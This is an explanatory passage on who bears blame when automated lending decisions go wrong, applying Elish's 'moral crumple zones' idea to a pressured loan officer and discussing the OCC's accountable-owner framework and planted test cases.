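When something goes wrong, responsibility often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on operators' errors, although confusing instruments and automation had also contributed.

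The loan officer who signs a decision based on a mislabelled gift is in a similar position. A supplier's agent chose the label, the credit department set the 35% limit, and a manager gave her nine minutes for a task that takes 20, but only her name is on the decision. She may still deserve some blame, particularly if she had time to open the statement and didn't. But if the lender only disciplines her, the next officer will face the same label and time limit.

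The usual remedy is to name an owner for each system. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's framework has boards and senior managers identify accountable executives and owners for each use of AI. This works only if the owner can see the test results, refuse a supplier's update, pay for more officers and stop the system; otherwise it just adds another person to blame.

After a serious error, the lender can ask whether another officer with the same screen and workload would probably have made it too. Planted cases can help answer this by showing how often other officers miss the same kind of mistake. If most of them miss it too, the lender should look to the people who chose the supplier, set the quota and approved the system, and give one of them the job of fixing the problem.
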